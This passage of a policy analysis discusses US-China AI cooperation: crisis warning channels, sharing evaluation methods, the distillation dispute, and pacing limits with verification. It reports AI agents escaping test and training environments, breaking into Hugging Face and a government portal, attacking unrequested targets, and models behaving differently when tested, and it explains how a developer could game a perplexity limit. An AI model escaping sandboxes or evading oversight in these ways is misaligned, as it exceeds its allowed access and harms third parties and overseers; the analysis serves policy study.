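The developer or the victim would usually detect an incident, since government officials do not monitor laboratories' internal systems. China may have better arrangements for reporting it to the government. Since November 2025 it has required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. These rules cover security breaches rather than AI misbehaviour, but an AI agent that broke into another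 company would often cause a reportable breach. Beijing could therefore learn about Chinese accidents sooner than Washington learns about American ones, though it might not share that information.

The US Treasury leads the talks, but the NSA, CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency hold most of the relevant knowledge. Intelligence officials will often have reason to object to sending a warning, because it shows what the United States knows. If the agencies have to settle that argument from scratch each time, many warnings will arrive too late to help.

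### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have noticed the break-in from its records of the test, and Hugging Face could have noticed it from its own logs. Neither company had a clear legal duty to tell the federal government.

The break-in would probably not have counted as a loss of control under California's law, because it caused no known injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either way about whether the incident qualified. New York's 72-hour reporting rule had not taken effect. A 2022 federal law provides for reports of serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but it puts the duty on victims in critical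 infrastructure, and a site that hosts AI models may not qualify.

Even a report filed under a strict deadline might have come too late to stop the attack. If the agents took one action every ten seconds, they would have finished their 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in about 49 hours, or sooner if several worked at once. A report filed at the 72-hour limit would have reached officials almost a day after the agents finished, and one filed at California's usual 15-day limit almost two weeks after. Reports on that timetable can help others look for damage, but stopping an attack in progress requires a phone call within hours.

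Washington probably would not have warned Beijing, because both companies are American. But Chinese laboratories publish their models on Hugging Face, and an intruder able to alter those files could have harmed people worldwide who downloaded them. Beijing would have had a legitimate interest in knowing which files to check.

A useful warning could have been short, giving the time of the intrusion, the systems affected, the technical traces to look for and whether the agents had stopped. OpenAI would not have had to explain how it built the model. Chinese officials would still have learned that an American laboratory had agents capable of such an attack, perhaps before it planned to release them. But the break-in became public anyway, so the warning would only have told them this sooner. The hole in OpenAI's test environment would have been more sensitive, because a spy might have used it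 too. Officials could have left it out, since nobody outside the company needed to know about it to protect themselves.

A break-in at a foreign government would be a better reason to use the channel. One had already happened in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. If the portal had been Chinese, investigators in Beijing could have traced the intrusion to an American company's computers and taken it for a U.S. government operation. A quick message explaining that the agent had acted by mistake, and when the company had shut it down, might have prevented retaliation. But a government that had ordered a real attack would send the same message. Beijing would have more reason to believe the message if earlier ones had proved true.

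### What earlier crisis lines achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August 1963. It was a teleprinter line rather than a telephone, and each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a hasty remark or a bad translation. Operators tested the line every hour.

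In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, in case Soviet commanders thought the Americans were joining the war. An AI warning would often serve the same purpose of explaining an act that could be mistaken for a hostile one.

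The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1988, routinely exchange standard notices about missile launches and the movement of weapons. Under the New START arms treaty alone, the two sides sent more than 25,000 notices in the 12 years to February 2023, or about six a day. The duty officers therefore knew the forms and could trust that someone would read them. In 2013 the two governments added cyber incidents to the centres' work. The Obama administration used that channel in October 2016 to tell Russia to stop interfering in the American election. Russia continued to deny that it had interfered, which no communication line could have changed.

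American experience with Beijing has been worse. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. American officials tried for hours to get senior Chinese officials to take their calls, although the two presidents had had a direct line since 1998. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

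The silence has two common explanations. Chinese officers may lack permission to say anything until the leadership has settled its position, or the leadership may withhold contact to show displeasure. A written notice would avoid the first problem, since a duty officer can pass on a message without authority to answer it. It would not solve the second, though a government that refuses to talk may still want to receive warnings.

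The existing lines between the two countries have sometimes worked. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. In September 2024 China gave Washington some advance notice before it test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. China appears to use these lines when it has planned the contact or wants something from it. Neither would be true in a sudden accident, so the AI channel would benefit from regular tests and minor notices that make its use routine before a serious incident.

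### The planned military memorandum

In September the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating better during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China's one-page statement gave few details. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a signing.

The memorandum may not change much. The two militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, and in 2015 they agreed on procedures for using it in a crisis, but China still refused Austin's call in 2023. The memorandum would be more useful if it committed each side to accept a call or message within a fixed time.

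The two governments will also need to decide which channel to use when an AI accident involves the armed forces. If an AI-guided drone strayed towards a Chinese ship, Chinese commanders would want an explanation from the Pentagon within minutes. A message from the Treasury might reach the wrong ministry in Beijing.

### Supporters and sceptics

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". The experience of the nuclear centres supports this, because regular exchanges in quiet years prepared their staff for bad ones. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stable relations more durable than friendship between two leaders.

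Sceptics worry that warnings could help Chinese hackers. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered software flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and researchers for the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that such reports reached the Ministry of State Security. A warning that described an unrepaired flaw could therefore also reach that ministry, which American prosecutors have linked to hacking campaigns. Washington could reduce this risk by waiting until the flaw is repaired, which would delay the warning, or by telling China how to protect itself without explaining the attack, which would make the warning less useful.

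China might also accept warnings and send none. The United States could sometimes detect this, because security companies would probably notice an attack that crossed borders, and American officials can test China's open-weight models. An accident that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory would be almost impossible to detect. But the United States can stop sending warnings if it receives none, and it would have lost little by trying.

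People who want stronger safety measures have a different objection, that a channel reports accidents but does not prevent them. Reuters reported that Bessent said after Shenzhen that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so he does not seem to expect the channel to prevent such attacks. The objection is fair, but it is a reason to add other measures rather than to go without a channel. A channel would be worth the small effort it requires if it kept even one AI accident from being mistaken for a deliberate attack.

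### What it would cost American developers

The channel as announced costs developers nothing. Even if Congress required them to report serious incidents to the federal government, the paperwork would be cheap. If three employees each spent two weeks documenting an incident, at $200 an hour, one report would cost $48,000. Ten a year would cost $480,000, a tiny sum for a frontier laboratory. Large developers in California already need staff and procedures for state reports.

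A reporting duty would not make a company wait to release a model. The month-long delays that could reduce the American lead come from testing and licensing, which a warning does not require. The government might still delay a model after reading a report, as it did in June when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

That possibility is probably a bigger problem than the paperwork, because a company that fears such a response has good reason to call an accident minor and keep quiet. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. A federal AI law could offer similar protection to developers that report promptly. It could also forbid officials to send Beijing a company's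 name or technical details without the company's consent, unless lives are at risk.

Such protection might let a careless company escape a penalty it deserved. But without a duty to report, Washington would often have nothing to send Beijing until the victim complained or a journalist found out, and by then Beijing could read about the incident in the press.

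## Exchanging methods for testing AI models

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. He named no tests, agencies or companies, and neither government has announced an exchange since. His phrase could mean anything from sharing a glossary, which would do American developers almost no harm, to letting Chinese officials query an unreleased American model, which would do them a great deal of harm.

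### From a shared vocabulary to shared models

The easiest step is to agree on terms and categories of risk. The two countries can use the same word for different tests. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content in its model tests, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The Biden administration instead asked how much more a model would help someone build a chemical weapon than the internet would. A model that refuses a blunt request but helps a chemist who never mentions weapons could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one. Explaining these categories would reveal only which dangers a government worries about.

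Procedures come next. They include how many attempts a model gets, how to score its answers, and how to build a "sandbox", a closed computer environment that an AI agent should not be able to leave. Much of this is already public, and anyone can download Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's software for running tests. The sensitive part is elicitation, the craft of drawing out the most that a model can do. In 2022 researchers in Tokyo and at Google found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised one model's score from 18% to 79%. Testers who don't use such tricks will underestimate a model, but a developer can use the same tricks to improve a product. Some companies now build that instruction into their reasoning models, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

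Sharing tests for dangerous abilities can reveal more than a testing technique. A tester needs an answer key to grade a model's advice on growing a virus, and a good key is close to a set of instructions. Even without the key, a reliable score would help someone trying to build a dangerous model, because it would show whether each change had made the model more capable of harm.

Some safety techniques also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers rarer and the model more useful. In OpenAI's experiments in 2022, people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model to those of a model more than 100 times its size that had not been trained this way. All the leading laboratories know about RLHF, so discussing it now would give away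 no advantage, but a new technique that improved both safety and capability would be worth keeping secret.

Test results reveal more about a particular company than test methods do. A score shows a rival where a model is weak, and a rival can use a report of a way past the model's safeguards to attack it until the developer fixes the flaw. Exchanging results would also be lopsided, because American officials can already download and test most of the leading Chinese models, while Chinese officials can't do the same with the leading American ones. Washington would gain most from Chinese results on unreleased models.

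In a joint test, both sides examine the same model, and each sees how skilled the other's testers are. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner with privileged access to the testing systems could tamper with them. The two governments could avoid most of these risks by choosing an open-weight model and running it on separate computers. Access to an unreleased closed model is the most sensitive step. A visitor who asked it enough questions would collect material for training a competitor, and one who copied the weights would have the whole product.

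This order is only a rough guide because the risk also depends on what is being tested. A joint test of whether a model invents facts in Mandarin would be much safer than a single page on how to get a model to help with a nerve agent.

### Which topics rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers at Western institutions, compared four areas of technical safety work. For each area they considered four risks:

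1. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere.
2. It could help the rival more than the leader.
3. It could expose secrets.
4. It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification methods and written protocols were easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. They could include a common definition of an AI incident, which the incident channel still lacks. Evaluations ranked lower mainly because they involve elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities, and because testing a model's cyber skills can require sensitive knowledge. The researchers did not advise against sharing evaluations, though, and thought tests for false or biased content carried little risk.

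The ranking is based on the writers' judgement, not on a survey or an experiment, and nobody at a Chinese institution took part. It also treats evaluations as one area, although a bias test and a bioweapons test probably differ more from each other than evaluations do from infrastructure.

Siddiqui and colleagues instead looked for what both countries say they care about. They collected 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of rule they discussed. Two of the researchers then separately graded how far the two countries agreed on each subject and resolved differences in their grades through discussion.

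| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

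The American half of this comparison is out of date because it draws heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked. The Chinese half is also out of date, because Chinese testing for severe risks has since grown. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard and dropped them from a later one. By July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, was publishing its own tests of whether models could help with biological weapons, deceive people or copy themselves. Chinese and American testers probably have more in common now than they did in 2024, even though the White House avoids the word "safety".

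Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss tests for abilities that matter to national security and leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies. The other study, which Saad Siddiqui also worked on, placed evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation. Tests can matter to both governments and still be risky to share. The two findings are compatible if officials discuss which dangers to test for and what result should stop a release, while each country keeps its test questions and answer keys secret.

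### The American and Chinese testers

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It can't demand a model or block a release, and it couldn't offer China the classified cyber tests, which the NSA runs. It also has no permanent leader, which weakens it further.

Chinese officials may also see CAISI as an advocate for China's competitors. Part of its job is to assess foreign models, and its reports on them have been unflattering. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models it chose for comparison. The finding may well be right, but publishing such comparisons will make it harder for CAISI to persuade Chinese testers to share their own results.

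China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research institutions launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The association represents China in meetings with foreign safety institutes, but it is a network whose members do the testing, and it has no regulatory power. That power belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which registers chatbots before their public launch.

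American officials would therefore need to work with both the association's scientists, who understand tests for loss of control, and the regulator, which can make companies run them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks an official dialogue matters because scientists can engage more freely once they have a "green light from the top", as he said at an event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

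### Joint tests so far

There is no public record of American and Chinese officials testing a model together. The closest precedent is a network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in November 2024 with nine partners, including Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. China is not a member. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. They tested harmless subjects such as general knowledge and skill in different languages, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two countries that exchange scores without agreeing on a method may therefore be comparing different things.

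The United States and Britain have gone further by testing unreleased American models together, including OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. That practice now looks less secure. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites a September report in the Financial Times that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's institute its latest model before release. An American company that won't show an unreleased model to a close ally is very unlikely to show one to China.

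Contacts between scientists have produced statements but no tests. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes several statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial meetings that began in 2023. At the first meeting, Chinese and Western scientists called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At a later meeting in Beijing, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without permission or deceiving regulators. Testers could turn these red lines into test procedures without learning anything about a company's products.

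Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, suggested similar subjects at the Brookings event. He wants technical exchanges on loss of control, sandboxes that actually contain a model, and models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. These seem the best subjects to start with. American laboratories also have something to learn, since OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July, and better sandboxes don't make anyone's models more capable.

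The United States has shared a safety device with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The same may be true of sandboxes, provided that engineers describe the principles and leave out the flaws in their own sandboxes.

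### The distillation dispute

The main obstacle to going further is that Washington accuses Chinese companies of already taking what they want from American models. The most detailed accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published on 8 September. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

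American laboratories restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly sent their questions through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a laboratory blocked one route, software switched to another. The most valuable material was the models' step-by-step reasoning, which shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy.

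The agencies published no logs that outsiders could check. One of their lists includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had published the original R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

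The agencies also called DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considered this the sharpest line in the document. But DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure covered only the final training run, not its earlier research.

China does not deny that its companies distil. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private, telling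 American officials at a July meeting in Chengdu that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

That offer may be worth little, because it is unclear whether distillation is legally theft. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors, but breaking those terms is usually a breach of contract rather than theft. In the United States, purely machine-written text has no copyright. Opening accounts under false names is easier to condemn, and the two governments might more easily agree on a rule against it.

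Chinese researchers have often described distillation openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, AsiaOne reported. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, the set would have totalled 10 million tokens and cost about $600 at o1's launch price. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had also distilled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

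A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Bessent goes further than the official, arguing that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us".

According to the public evidence, distillation can pass on particular skills quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't reproduce a leading model's full abilities. It also can't account for the efficient designs that Asia Times (2026) says Chinese laboratories use to save computing power. The agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Fable 5, but Fable 5 was offline for 19 of the 34 days before K3's release, so Moonshot probably used the data to refine a model it had already largely trained. Bessent's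 "never" would be right only if Chinese companies did nothing but copy.

The dispute matters for an exchange on testing even if distillation explains only part of China's progress, because American companies will hesitate to send results to a government they believe tolerates the practice. There is also a technical difficulty, because the agencies recommended that American companies subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distilling. A Chinese safety tester who sends thousands of unusual questions through a reseller looks much like a distiller, and might unknowingly measure a degraded model.

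The accusation did not stop the diplomacy, however. Seventeen days after the agencies published it, the two governments announced the AI dialogue.

### What American developers would give up

An exchange limited to vocabulary and general procedures would put almost no burden on American developers, because CAISI can describe its own methods. The test questions most need protection. If they leaked into a model's training data, the model's score would rise without any gain in ability, and Washington would lose one of its better ways of measuring Chinese progress.

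Americans would benefit if Chinese laboratories tested their models more thoroughly, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public. A Chinese company that discovered before release that its model could break into networks might strengthen the safeguards or keep the weights private, but it might publish them anyway. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, expected the talks to produce only "toothless risk management clauses", and a list of voluntary best practices would fit that description.

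Sharing test results would be riskier than sharing methods, and the risk would depend on how detailed the results were. A pass-or-fail summary would help a rival little, but 5,000 full transcripts would make a training set as large as the one the Shanghai researchers used. Chinese officials could also quote a bad result to customers in other countries, much as American companies can quote CAISI's report on DeepSeek. Officials should therefore need the developer's consent before they share results for a closed model, and the results should leave out any flaw that has not been fixed.

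Giving visiting testers access to models would carry the most risk. A joint test with 100,000 questions, at 2,000 tokens an answer, would produce 200 million tokens, or 20 times the Shanghai set. For a model already on sale, that would add little to the billions of tokens that Chinese companies have allegedly taken. For an unreleased model, it would give a competitor a head start of weeks or months, and the American lead is perhaps only four to eight months. A developer could reduce the risk by running the visitors' questions itself and returning only the scores, but the visitors would have to trust those scores.

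China has its own reason to want access to American models. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Anthropic's Mythos made Beijing fear that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Her colleague Paul Triolo suggests that Washington consider including China in arrangements for defensive use. Some of this cooperation would not require giving anyone in China access to a model. American companies could use their models to find flaws in open-source software that both countries run, then publish the repairs.

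## Agreed limits on frontier models, and how they could be checked

An agreed limit would go further than a warning or a shared test, because it could bar American companies from building something they want to build. Neither government has proposed such a limit for frontier models. The proposals come mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies it would bind, and do not specify where the limit would be set.

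### Proposals to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its next generation (recursive self-improvement). The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

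His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back a product.
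3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown would not necessarily end the United States' lead.

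In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted Washington to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety, and he outlined a US law that would include "speed limits" on self-improvement. He noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration therefore seems more open to outside scrutiny of AI labs than to limits on what they build.

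Later in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on a shared measure called perplexity, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability should loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold.

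Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the plan names no first limit, no inspector and no penalty. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) considered *People must remain in control of the future* a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair criticism of the text, but OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop. In September, after an agent got out of a training environment, the company temporarily halted work on its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost".

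These proposals mix two kinds of limit, a fixed ceiling on ability and a speed limit on its growth, which would affect the American lead differently. Suppose that models in both countries gain 12 points a year on some scale of ability and that American models are six points ahead. Under a ceiling set at the current American level, American companies would stop and Chinese ones would catch up in six months. Under a speed limit of six points a year for both, the gap would stay at six points, and Chinese companies would need a year instead of six months to reach the current American level. Washington should therefore prefer a speed limit, and Beijing has reason to prefer a ceiling.

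### What perplexity measures

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Its perplexity is low if it gives high probabilities to the words that do come next.

Suppose a model gives the four words of a test text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Each halving of probability counts as one bit of surprise, so the words have 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average, which here is 2² = 4. This is the perplexity the model would have if it spread its probability evenly over four possible words each time. A stronger model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would average one bit and have a perplexity of 2. A limit that forbade perplexity below 3 would allow the first model but not the second.

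Researchers call the average before the last step "loss" and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The measure is attractive because it has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea but found three problems with basing a limit on loss.

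The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. A Chinese account of Kaplan's article, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

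Kaplan also warned that a developer can make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. In the example above, the stronger developer could train its model to give one of the four words a probability of 1/32. The losses on the four words would then be 1, 1, 1 and 5 bits, an average of 2, and the perplexity would rise to 4. The model would look like the weaker one, even though avoiding one word would hardly make it less useful.

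His last objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, share several of these concerns in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) but would still support the limit as a start. They expect outside auditors to catch crude tricks, but only by reading the training data and algorithms. An American laboratory might accept that from an American auditor, but if the auditor reported to Beijing, the laboratory would be giving away its most valuable secrets.

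A limit on training compute would be easier to check from outside, but compute is an even less reliable measure of capability. Kaplan considers loss a far better guide. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations per training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap at that level, which is the threshold in California's law, would not have restricted those models.

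### Narrower limits

A government can more easily accept a ban on something it does not want to do, such as Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Roytburg notes that Amodei wanted governments to then build ways to check each other's promises, and finally a global alert system.

The ban would add little to international law. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids its members, which include the United States and China, to develop such weapons by any means. But the convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded a secret weapons programme, and Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist in the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it feared that visits would expose American companies' trade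 secrets. Inspections of AI laboratories would raise the same objection.

An AI agreement could also require developers, for example, to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and to keep its weights private if its safeguards fail. The leading American laboratories already run such tests and sell their best models through services they can monitor. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights would have to change more, as would American developers of open models, because anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. The rule would generally burden Chinese developers more than American ones, so it would be easier to argue for in Washington and harder in Beijing.

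In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and promised an AI system to verify compliance. His objection to global control of AI therefore may not extend to every use of AI in verifying arms agreements.

Speed limits on self-improvement would affect laboratories much more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. The division of compute is probably the easiest for an outsider to check, because it leaves records on the machines. Measuring the share of research done by AI requires judgement, since a researcher and an agent may both have contributed to the same idea.

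### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

Trump's main reason for refusing limits is competition. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland in September, according to ABC News. On the day of the summit, he also said leaving AI as it was would be "China's position also," Roytburg reported.

China's foreign ministry rejected calls to slow down in September. Xi's promise to keep AI under human control doesn't conflict with that, since it sets no limit on capability. A limit on the pace of AI development would keep Chinese companies behind American ones, and Amodei wants to combine his version with chip controls, which Beijing would hardly see as a neutral safety measure. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI organisation that China launched in July, raised the general worry at the Security Council, arguing that nobody should use safety measures as "instruments of denial of technology".

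Some American critics distrust the companies that ask for limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself.

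The kind of limit a company proposes gives some clue to its motives. A leading company would lose from a fixed ceiling, because its rivals would catch up, but it could gain from a speed limit that preserved its lead. Amodei's proposals resemble a speed limit, so Karpf's suspicion is reasonable, and it is a good argument for letting an independent body set the pace. But Amodei could be right about the danger even if his company would profit from limits, so the suspicion is a weak argument against having them.

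### When cheating pays

In the earlier example, a speed limit of six points a year preserved the American lead. If Chinese companies secretly continued at 12 points a year while American companies obeyed the limit, the lead would vanish in one year, and after two years China would be six points ahead. Whether the limit protects the lead therefore depends on how quickly each side would notice cheating by the other.

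Suppose a party gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if the other catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating then brings an expected gain of (1 − *p*)G and an expected loss of *p*L, so compliance pays when

*p*L > (1 − *p*)G, or *p* > G / (G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 30, the chance of detection, *p*, must exceed 10/40, or one quarter, so inspectors would not need to catch every violation. But if a government believed that a secret model could give it a decisive military advantage, G might be 90. With L still at 30, *p* would then have to exceed 90/120, or three quarters.

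The loss L depends on how the other side would respond. The United States could resume development at full speed and tighten its export controls, and its larger supply of chips makes that a serious threat. But the threat adds to L only if China expects Washington to carry it out, as China's missed purchases under the Phase One trade deal showed.

A 10% chance of detection each year adds up to about 27% over three years, which is just enough in the first case. But three years would be too long to wait if cheating could defeat a speed limit in one. The simple formula also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

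### Ways of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches to checking rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Several weak methods can work in combination. If each of the six had a 5% chance of catching a violation, independent of the others, the combined chance would be about 26%. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, however, because a hidden data centre would defeat several methods at once. The researchers also cautioned that some of the technology did not exist yet or had not been rigorously tested.

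| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much compute a country has | Purchases and factory output | Feasible for new chips; older ones are scattered |
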